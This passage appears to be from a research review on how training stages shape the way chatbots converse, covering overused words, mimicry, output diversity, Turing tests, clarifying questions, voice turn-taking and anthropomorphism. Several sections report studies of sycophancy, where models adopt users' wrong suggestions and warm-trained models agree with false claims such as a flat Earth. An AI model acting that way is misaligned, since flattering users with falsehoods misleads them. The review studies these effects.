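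Even if the preference is real, it is far too weak to explain the rise of "nuanced" by itself. In the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. With β = 3, the formula for π_new would make texts rich in such words at most a third more common, but "nuanced" became 84 times as common. An 84-fold increase would require a β of about 46. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word had become conspicuous. That is possible, but the raters' choices still don't show a preference for "nuanced", the most extreme case.

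The two Llama versions also differ in SFT, safety training and training in tool use. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has linked any of these to overused words. But the stories about Elias in his lighthouse suggest that a small share of post-training examples can dominate a model's output, so SFT remains a plausible source of the overused words.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found a similar pattern in grammar and style as a whole. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, they gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres and compared the continuations with the originals. They measured style on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber had derived from features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from informal, interactive writing, with many uses of "you" and verbs such as "believe", to dense, informational writing. Most models'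 continuations were more informational than the human ones.

Human writers' style also varies within a text, so the researchers scaled each model's error by how much the two halves of the original texts differed. By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to people, with an error comparable to the difference between two halves of a human text. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. In one example, a memoir describes using the word "hope" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama continued in the same plain style, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

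Most of the 16 models have no public base version, so Llama 3.1 provides the only clean pair of a base model and its assistant version. The assistants also needed an instruction to continue the text in the same style, while the base models continued it without one. Instructions can change a chatbot's style even after all training has ended. When GPT-3.5 received the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, its English style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. In Czech, the researchers couldn't compare base models with assistants because no true base model wrote usable text.

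### Mimicry and other features of dialogue

In conversation, base models are sometimes further from people than assistants are. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested mimicry in film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues by learners of English. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models write one speaker's part from the sixth turn on, then compared each reply with the turn before it and with the human reply it replaced.

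In 79.2% of the tests, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than people did, and in 62.5% they matched its length more closely. Instruction tuning usually reduced this copying, bringing the models closer to people. The exception was names, which the instruction-tuned models repeated too often and the base models repeated about as often as people did.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that the excess comes from pretraining. A base model learns to continue documents, many of which have one author and a consistent style, so it also continues the style of whoever spoke last. Post-training encourages a model to add something new. In one dialogue, a shop assistant points out a shelf of medicines. The base version of Gemma answers "Thank you", while the instruction-tuned version says "Great" and asks the price of a bottle of 200. If this explanation is right, pretraining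 makes models differ from people in this way, and post-training reduces the difference.

This doesn't contradict the simulated telephone calls, in which GPT-4 and Claude echoed each other far more than people do. The extra echoing was mainly in meaning and grammar, which Blevins and colleagues didn't measure. They also cut replies off after 40 tokens, which hides any tendency to go on too long, and most of their dialogues came from scripts or written exercises.

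Base models don't do better on other tests of dialogue either. In the studies of simulated users, they were no better than assistants at writing a user's next message, and worse at predicting users' real messages. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares how well models predict individual words in existing text. Llama 2's chat version and a DPO-trained version of OLMo were worse than their base models overall, but better at predicting conversational phrases such as "have a word with". Base models may therefore be closer to human writing in general, but not to human conversation.

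### Why base models are hard to test

A base model's results depend heavily on how researchers question it. In Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests, three base models scored between 59.0% and 78.4% for giving up correct answers under pressure, and all three scored lower after supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that models gave in to a bare objection more often after post-training.

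Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and then argued with them in up to four steps, from a simple objection to an invented citation, whereas Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter and objected once, without giving a reason. Yao and colleagues also had to leave out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. A base model that changes its answer under a long argument may be giving in to the user, or it may just be continuing the text with a plausible reply in which the speaker changes their mind.

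Confidence complicates the comparison further. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs the lead of its first choice, which they define as

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggestion 20%, a lead of 1.1 in natural log probability. After post-training, the figures might be 98% and 0.5%, a lead of 5.3. A remark that shifts both models by 2 towards the suggestion would change only the base model's answer. In the real models, post-training increased the lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty. So an assistant that changes its answer less often than its base model may only be more certain, including when it is wrong.

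This certainty did little to stop most post-trained models from adopting a user's wrong suggestion in conversation. When the user said "I think the answer is B" before asking the question, the models adopted the wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the user said it after the model had answered, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. Qwen2.5's assistant was the exception and largely kept the answers it was most certain of.

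Base models may also fail to produce anything measurable. In the study of games, they put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers when the prompt ended with a rigid format to complete, but less than 10% with some looser wordings. Researchers usually discard unusable output, as Yang and colleagues did in their test of personal advice. The remaining replies are the ones in which the base model happened to behave most like an assistant, or at least like a coherent speaker.

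Recent base models are also not purely a product of human text. Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 partly because OpenAI trained it before chatbot output became common on the web. Developers have also added a stage called mid-training, when they train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts before post-training. This set can include dialogues in chat format. In SmolLM3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the rise in agreement with users' opinions came during mid-training. Whether that rise counts as coming before or after post-training depends largely on how the stages are defined.

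### Following one model through every stage

Comparing two versions of a model can't separate the effects of SFT, preference training and safety training, but a model with a public version from each stage allows a finer test. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used OLMo 3, whose developers released three lines of 7-billion-parameter models. The Think line reasons before it answers, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line goes straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

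| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines lost similar amounts of variety overall, but at different stages. Almost all of the Think line's loss occurred during SFT, while a large share of the Instruct line's occurred during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the SFT data. Two other models generated all the Think line's examples, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. Testing only one line would therefore have given a misleading picture of how much each stage contributes.

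The stages do not form a simple sequence, however, because the developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model, which had already been through SFT and had 38% of the base model's variety. After the Instruct SFT, the model had 62%, so this round increased variety. The study also did not compare the models with people, and a base model's answers can differ because some of them are poor. When another model judged their stories, the Think and Instruct versions beat the base model more than 97% of the time.

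The stage at which chatbots start agreeing with users depends on which kind of agreement researchers measure. In the test of personal advice, Yang and colleagues scored three habits separately: comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the assumptions in the user's question. The first two rose sharply at SFT in all three model families. The third was already common in the base models, which supports the pretraining explanation for that habit.

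*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and then stayed level. Yang and colleagues had found that DPO raised the model's scores by only two to four percentage points. A habit can therefore seem to arise at DPO in one test and earlier in another, even in the same model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also follows 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 through these stages.

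Blank and colleagues then repeated DPO with each half of the preference data. In one half, a GPT model had judged which reply was better. In the other, one model had written the preferred replies and another the rejected ones. The GPT-judged half produced less than half of the increase, while the other half produced more agreement than the full dataset. The sycophancy of the model that wrote the preferred replies, relative to the model that wrote the rejected ones, predicted how sycophantic the trained model would become. The chatbot apparently picked up the habits of the model that wrote the preferred replies, without any rater having favored agreement.

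Nobody seems to have tracked the other conversational differences in this way. Shaikh and colleagues measured grounding acts throughout SFT and DPO on Mistral 7B, but they didn't start from the base model. In a fuller experiment, researchers could give every version of OLMo 3 the same human conversations, cut off at the same points, and compare each version's next turn with the person's. They would measure words per turn, count questions, acknowledgements, repairs and instances of mimicry, and record whether each of these came where a person would have put it. They would also need a second part with live users, since a fixed transcript can't show how a model's early guesses affect its later turns.

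The base model would have to receive each conversation as a plain transcript. The later versions should receive it both as a transcript and in their usual chat format, so that researchers can distinguish the effects of the format from those of training. Researchers would also need to report how many replies they discarded at each stage and rerun SFT for the Instruct line from the base model.

The explanations predict different results. If web text causes the shortage of questions, the base model should already ask too few. If the example dialogues cause it, questions should become rarer during SFT, and if preferences cause it, they should become rarer during DPO. Testing the effect of guardrails would require another training run without the safety examples. Even a sharp drop during DPO wouldn't prove that human raters dislike questions, because the preference data for OLMo 3 came from models.

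## Can prompting or retraining make chatbots converse more like people?

If a new prompt or reward makes a chatbot converse more like a person, the difference it removed can't be inherent in language models. The fix doesn't show what originally caused the difference, because a reward can suppress even a habit that came from web text. But developers can learn from it what they could change, and with what trade-offs.

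### Prompts

A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can only bring out behavior the model is already capable of. In a Turing test that Jones and Bergen published in 2025, interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and a chatbot for five minutes, in side-by-side windows, then decided which was the person. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted student interested in internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the persona.

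If interrogators couldn't tell a chatbot from a human, they would pick it as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 far more often, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps the persona fitted their idea of a person better than the real strangers did.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that the interrogators had missed. They asked newer models to pick the human conversation in each of 557 pairs from the same test, which also included other chatbots. The table shows how often each judge was right.

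| Judge | All pairs | Chatbot without a persona | Chatbot with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

The persona misled the AI judges too, though less than it misled people. It had little effect on GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is. GPTZero classified 89.4% of all pairs correctly when given only the replies of the person and the chatbot. A classifier based on word frequencies did no better than chance, so a few overused words can't have been what distinguished the chatbots. The persona evidently hid the differences that people look for and left others in place. However, GPTZero may have had an advantage, because its developers could have trained it on text from the same chatbots.

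A five-minute chat also leaves out most of what earlier studies measured. The interrogator asks questions to identify the chatbot, which never has to find out what a user needs or recover from a wrong guess ten turns earlier. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) similarly objects that the classic test covers only a narrow range of conversation. The result does seem to hold elsewhere, since *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the test in Finland.

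A chatbot that plays a student is less accurate because it has to invent a life. Making a chatbot sound more human may also change the meaning of what it writes. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) tested several ways of making nine open models imitate particular people's replies. Classifiers still recognized the machine text 70–80% of the time. Examples of a person's style helped a little, while persona descriptions sometimes made the text easier to detect. Replies that sounded more human also tended to be further in meaning from what the person had written.

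Prompts that ask for a specific behavior often produce too much of it. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions made it ask more of them than human supporters did. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model a similar instruction and had people write documents with it. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Based on the reported times, sessions took about 6% longer than with the same model without the instruction. Verbalized Sampling, the prompt that asks for several replies at once, adds variety but gives users more text to read.

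### Training on a score for human-likeness

Preference training can change a model's default behavior, but it needs a reward, and there is no obvious way to measure how human a conversation sounds. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) builds a measure from the same 557 pairs of conversations. GPT-5 guessed which conversation in each pair involved a human and gave its reasons. It was right only 64.8% of the time, but the researchers mainly needed its reasons, and they grouped 2,735 of these into 32 statements, such as one about keeping replies brief and casual.

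GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement, and a logistic regression learned which ratings best separated people from chatbots. The researchers kept the 16 statements with the largest weights:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆

Here a₁ to a₁₆ are the ratings, w₁ to w₁₆ are their weights, and b is a constant. One more point for brevity adds 1.37 to the score, and one more for typos and uneven punctuation adds 0.71. One more point for natural follow-up questions subtracts 0.43, even though GPT-3.5 already asked them too rarely in the role of a supporter. The negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that people asked fewer of them, because the traits overlap and their weights are estimated together. The score measures how people behave when a stranger is trying to work out whether they are human, and they may ask fewer follow-up questions then than in other conversations.

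To produce training data, the researchers invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography and a reason to see a doctor. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba wrote seven dialogues for each patient, 12,600 in all, and GPT-5 scored each dialogue with the questionnaire. The researchers then paired dialogues about the same patient whose scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used the resulting 7,175 pairs to train seven open chatbots, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, through DPO. Like the proposed penalty for agreement, this method changes only what training rewards.

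A model wrote every preferred dialogue in this process, and GPT-5 was the judge. It supplied the reasons and filled in the questionnaires, and so decided which machine-written patient sounded most human. Human data entered only through the regression, which used the true labels from the Turing test. The score still generalized to a separate set of medical conversations, where a dialogue with a person scored higher than one with GPT-3.5 in about 91% of random pairings.

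In the final evaluation, 69 participants played a doctor, chatted with two chatbot patients side by side and judged which seemed more human. Counting ties as half a win, the HAL version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the same chatbot without the extra training won 53.6%, and GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%. The published counts imply that only 108 of the 326 comparisons set the two Qwen versions against each other, so the eight-point gap is at most weak evidence that the extra training helped. But 22 of the 55 participants who explained their choices mentioned brevity, so GPT-5's questionnaire had captured something that people also notice.

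Hasan and colleagues found that training did not generally lower scores on two tests of emotional intelligence. On one test, the Qwen chatbot's score fell slightly from 54.7 to 52.3, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 40.8 to 49.0. These tests provide little evidence about factual accuracy or safety. Brevity is a safer goal for a pretend patient than for an assistant, whose user may need the explanation that this training discourages. The Qwen chatbot's ratings for brevity and follow-up questions varied less after training, so its conversations became more alike in these respects even as people found them more human.

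### Rewards that look beyond the next reply

If raters undervalue questions because they never see what happens after a question, the reward could take the rest of the conversation into account. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won the football final, and 60% of the people who ask this mean soccer. The chatbot can answer about soccer at once or ask which sport the user means. A rater who sees only this reply might give the answer 0.8 and the question 0.4. If each reply is instead scored by whether the user ends up with the right result, the immediate answer scores 0.6. The question scores 0.8 if it leads to the right answer 90% of the time and loses 0.1 for the extra effort.

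If the chatbot initially asks 20% of the time, then with β = 3 in the formula for π_new, the single-turn reward lowers this to 7% and the look-ahead reward raises it to 31%. If 85% of people meant soccer, the immediate answer would score 0.85 and rightly beat asking under both rewards.

Zhang and colleagues used a rule of this kind when they trained on simulated users' preferences, and they broke ties in favor of the direct answer. Their version of Llama 3 that always asked a question first reached an F1 of 36.5, compared with 24.8 for a version that always answered directly, but it required an extra turn from every user. A version that could choose asked a question about 57% of the time and scored 29.1, keeping little more than a third of the gain.

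Some of the gain may come from the simulated users. Asking clarifying questions also raised F1 on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, although these had nothing to clarify. Unlike a real person seeking an answer, the simulated user had access to the correct answer when it replied. Its replies may have included hints, even though the researchers removed replies that contained the answer itself.

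Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer tasks. For each possible reply, their method simulates how the conversation might continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and averages a reward over these futures:

reward = task success + judge's rating − min(λ × tokens, 1)

Task success is how well the final document, program or answer matches a known solution. Another model rates how engaging the conversation was. The last term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, scaled by λ. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation.

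In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary Llama model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lowercase and deletes common words, without asking whether the user wants this. The user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The trained model first asks which options the user wants, and its program passes every test. When the researchers scored the two opening replies, a judge rated the program higher for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored higher on the reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation.

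In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the ordinary one. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, answering 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about four more useful questions and 16 more unnecessary ones per 100 requests.

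Training on simulated users may also prepare a chatbot for users who don't behave like real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small chatbot that differed only in which simulated user they practiced with. One copy practiced with an ordinary assistant playing the user, and another with a version of that assistant fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done. The researchers then asked 283 people to write with two chatbots at a time and choose the better reply at each turn.

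The chatbot that had practiced with the role-playing assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. Yet when it talked with its practice partner, its score from AI judges had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The chatbot that had practiced with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained version. Some people found its replies too long or too literary, and it did not improve at numbers or code on a separate benchmark.

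Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a simulated user, yet people liked the result. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues' reward checked the outcome against a known solution, while Suh and colleagues relied on AI judges' ratings of the conversation. Researchers are now trying to improve the simulated users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) takes a model fine-tuned on data from real users and adds reinforcement learning that rewards staying on task and sounding natural. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares its own reward with two others, one for matching the content of a real user's message and one for giving that message a high probability.

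None of these rewards directly measures how humanlike a chatbot is. They encourage questions that help with a task, but a person in the same position might ask different questions or guess.

### Learning when to speak

A voice agent also has to decide when to reply. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) report in *Everything Counts* that most commercial voice agents wait for a silence of a certain length and then answer. Such an agent doesn't predict the end of a turn as people do, so it will either reply late or interrupt anyone who pauses to think. It may also stop talking when the user says "uh-huh" and treat this as a turn that needs an answer.

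Users have to work around voice systems that treat silence as a cue to reply. Rudaz and colleagues analyzed recordings of people talking to a museum robot in 2022 and to ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025, some of them while playing cards. In both settings, people were careful about what they said because any remark could trigger a reply. ChatGPT's language model could produce a much wider range of replies than the robot, but apparently still relied on silence to time them. A better-trained language model wouldn't solve this problem if silence still triggered replies.

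Full-duplex models, which listen while they speak, can start, continue or stop speaking at any moment. Almost no commercial products used them yet in 2025. Training them also requires a reward for good timing, which can't just be a count of interruptions because some interruptions are welcome.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a reward model to detect four timing errors: breaking in during a pause, giving up a turn because the user said "uh-huh", replying too late, and continuing to talk when the user tries to interrupt. The model also checks whether the reply makes sense, including whether the agent loses the topic after an interruption. It writes one analysis of content and one of timing, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

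The reward model first learned to locate pauses, overlaps and interruptions in recordings, then to imitate written assessments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finally received rewards for giving the correct score. Almost all the recordings were synthetic (about 146 hours, compared with about 10 hours of real conversation) because this let the researchers set the length of every silence and overlap.

The reward model correctly judged 98.5% of synthetic dialogues similar to those in its training, but only 77.3% of real conversations between people and machines. GPT-4o scored 68.2% on the same real conversations. These percentages are consistent with a test of 44 recordings, which would make the difference between the two models only four recordings. A voice agent trained with this kind of reward model would sometimes receive a reward for bad timing, and it could learn to repeat errors the reward model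 misses. Users could then have a more realistic agent but a different set of errors to work around.

### Restoring variety

Preference training and SFT can both make a model's replies too alike, but more SFT can also correct this if the examples come from the right people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

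C = Σ p(a)²

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio of 1 when the model's answers vary as much as people's. A higher ratio means the model's answers are too alike, and a lower one means they are too varied. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, C is 0.58. A model that says yes 95% of the time has a C of about 0.91, so the ratio is 1.56.

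The researchers prove that the model's C can differ from the human C by at most the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. So a model that learns the probabilities of people's answers closely enough must also roughly match their variety.

Fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of people's answers brought four small chatbots within 10% of the human level of variety on each of three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the chatbots gave answers that were too alike, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. In a further test using computer programs written by people, fine-tuning also moved all four chatbots closer to the human level. Two had started with programs that were too alike and two with programs that were too varied.

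Fine-tuning on too few examples can move a chatbot further from the human level. One chatbot began near that level, but its ratio on an American survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. A model can also match the variety in people's answers without predicting the answers correctly. If it answers yes 30% of the time when 70% of people do, its ratio is exactly 1. Centaur, which was trained on participants' answers, is evidence that such data can improve the predictions themselves.

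Nobody has shown that 3,000 examples would be enough for conversation, which allows far more possible replies than a survey has options. Training on human talk can also make a model more like people on one measure but less like them on another. For example, fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's simulated meetings about as inconsistent as real ones but far more repetitive.

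## Should a chatbot talk like a person?

Talking more like a person would not always make a chatbot better. Real meetings are full of interruptions and unanswered questions, and hardly anyone wants an assistant that imitates them. People disagree about whether chatbots should adopt the habits people value in each other, such as asking before giving advice, showing sympathy and speaking as someone with feelings.

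### Better understanding or misplaced trust

Supporters of human-like conversation argue that it prevents misunderstandings, because a chatbot that asks what a user means has less need to guess. Tutors also have to ask what a student already knows, and anyone offering emotional support has to ask what happened. A chatbot used for conversation practice needs to sound human, since a medical student, for example, would learn little from a simulated patient who lists symptoms in bullet points.

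Conversation can also make a system more pleasant to use. Charles and colleagues (2026) cite research in health care and customer service in which people felt more comfortable and better understood with chatbots than with menus or web pages. But it is easy to be more pleasant than a menu, and a chatbot that talks plainly might do as well as one that acts like a friend.

Opponents reply that a chatbot should sound like what it is. In *HumT DumT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky trace this objection to Shneiderman, who warned in 1993 that giving technology human qualities can mislead users. In one of their examples, a program opens a quiz with "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions", when "This is a multiple choice exercise" would do.

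One worry is that people will trust such a program too much. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, making a chatbot more conversational led people to trust it more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Another worry is attachment, particularly among people in distress. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (Maeda, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot and found that emotional prompts drew more human-like expressions. Chatbots may therefore act most human-like with vulnerable users. The US advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require a "non-personified" default for users under 18. The chatbot would still answer in plain language, but identify itself as an automated system and express no emotions or bonds.

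The evidence for both worries is mixed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. On average, participants saw the most human-like version of a chatbot as more human, but the effects on trust and engagement differed between countries. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

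The two sides may also mean different things when they call a chatbot human-like. Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, analyzed the impressions of 373 people and found that the capacity to communicate and the capacity to feel and desire were separate dimensions. A chatbot can ask "Which of your friends is upset?" without implying that it has friends too. So someone can consistently want chatbots to ask more questions and to stop claiming feelings.

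### What people accept from a machine

*Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs* (Kim, Bowler and Gatys, 2026), a study from Apple, tested which human habits people consider appropriate for a chatbot. It generated 21,000 five-turn conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5-mini simulated the users, who wanted anything from advice to romance and were sometimes lonely or full of self-doubt. Three other OpenAI models checked every reply for 14 behaviors in three groups. The first group is claims about the self, such as having feelings, a personal history or a body. The second is building a relationship, for example through empathy, agreement or curiosity about the user. The third is setting limits, such as refusing a request, acknowledging being an AI or suggesting outside help.

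Empathy was the most common behavior in all four models, and it rose sharply when the simulated user was lonely or self-critical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rates in all three groups. It claimed inner states most often and also set the most limits, so these behaviors aren't opposite ends of a single scale.

Kim and colleagues asked 138 employees of a US technology company to judge these behaviors in 1,077 replies. Three employees read each reply, marked the behaviors they noticed, and rated how appropriate each one was, first from a model and then as if a person had written the same reply. They found claims about the self and expressions of friendship or romance less appropriate from a model than from a person, but they found setting limits more appropriate from a model.

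Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because a person can truthfully claim to have a body and has no reason to acknowledge being an AI. The ratings of refusals and suggestions to seek help are more informative, since people do those things too.

The employees mostly accepted sympathy from a model, giving empathy the top mark in 72% of ratings and agreement the top mark in 75%. Their comments suggest that this acceptance had limits. One objected to "I'm here for you!" because it might make the user emotionally dependent, and proposed "I'm here to help" instead. Another accepted "great tweaks!" as a response to a user's revisions, but a third criticized a model for fully agreeing with a plan to gamble away an inheritance in Las Vegas.

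The employees rated claims about the self as less appropriate in role-play and romance than in advice or small talk. The role-play result may seem surprising, since one of the prompts asks the model to play the user's husband as practice for a difficult talk, and the practice would be less useful if the husband had no feelings. The claims may have been bolder in role-play and romance. In a small-talk example, GPT-4.1-mini mentions a recent "small win" in helping somebody find the right words, while in a romantic one it describes meeting the user's gaze across a café table.

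These ratings show what one company's employees consider proper, which may differ from what other people would accept. People who work in technology may know more about how chatbots function than a lonely teenager does, and may be quicker to notice flattery. The employees' agreement on which behaviors a reply contained was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since they rated only behaviors they had noticed, the averages leave out anyone who didn't notice a claim or didn't count it as one. At least 875 of the 1,077 replies came from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini. The employees also guessed how each reply would affect a user, but the users were simulated, so nobody could check those guesses.

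#### Side effects of a system prompt

Kim and colleagues then tried to change GPT-4.1-mini's behavior to match these judgments. The model was to stop claiming feelings, a history, a body or a relationship with the user, while showing as much empathy and agreement and setting as many limits as before. They wrote one system prompt by hand. For the other, they used software that tested a prompt, had a model propose a better wording, and repeated this for 31 rounds. It scored each version by

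average of (1 − |actual rate − target rate|)

over 11 behaviors. The target was zero for the four unwanted behaviors and the usual rate for the other seven.

With the ordinary prompt, the four unwanted behaviors appeared in an average of 4.71% of the model's first replies. The handwritten prompt lowered this to 2.38% and the optimized one to 1.81%. But the handwritten prompt also included instructions to be warm and to explain what the model could and couldn't do, and the model overdid both. Empathy rose by 8 percentage points and statements about its limitations by 12.57 points.

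The optimized prompt kept empathy and limits close to their usual rates but reduced curiosity about the user by 7.62 points, probably because it included an instruction not to ask follow-up questions unless the task required them. Curiosity was not among the 11 scored behaviors, so losing it did not lower the prompt's score. This is a bad tradeoff for anyone who values human-like conversation because it prevents misunderstandings. The prompt reduced each unwanted behavior by less than three points on average, partly by discouraging questions, which chatbots in helping roles already ask too rarely.

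### The cost of warmth

People accept sympathy from a model, but training a model to be sympathetic can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then used SFT on the rewritten replies to train five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

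On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the article's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. (The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions, because the averages in the article range from 4.9 to 12.1.)

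Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The models had not generally become less capable, since they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only to 6.99 points. The most important check was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the model and the test, error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to reduce accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently.

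The cold replies were also more direct and concise, so directness rather than coldness may have protected accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only two ways of making a model warm, fine-tuning and a system prompt, and other methods might not reduce accuracy as much. A good doctor can comfort a patient and still correct a dangerous mistake, and they suggest training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether that would work. People do soften the truth for a sad friend, so a chatbot that does the same is more human-like, but a user with a medical question should not want it to be human-like in that way.

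### Whether people prefer a human tone

Developers might give chatbots a friendly tone because they assume that users like it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky tested this assumption with a score for human-like tone, which they calculated with GPT-2, an older language model:

score = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)]

P is the probability the model gives to the phrase followed by the text. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it more often than things do, while computer code scores below zero.

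Across five collections of preference data, the preferred replies had significantly lower scores than the rejected ones, but the differences were very small. In the collection with the largest difference, the probability ratio was about 4% lower for preferred replies. Greetings were an exception. There the ratio was 3% higher for preferred replies, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

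Another problem is that the two replies in a pair often came from different models. When someone asked "how old are you?", one model claimed to be 30 and another answered that it was an AI. Raters could prefer the second because it was true, whatever they thought of its tone. The score also doesn't quite measure humanness. It correlated at 0.87 with a similar score for social closeness, so a letter from a tax adviser would probably score low even though a person wrote it.

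Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky then used DPO to make a small Llama model sound less human. On 500 prompts where the tone of its replies had clearly changed, people preferred the new version 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who preferred the new version found it less wordy or disliked an AI implying it was sorry, while those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging. Users evidently differ on tone, so a developer who wants to please them has little reason to impose either style on everyone.

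### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

People's preference for agreement is clearer, but the conversations they enjoy may not be the ones that help them think. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It Is People Who Choose the AI That Agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes a study in which Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behavior.

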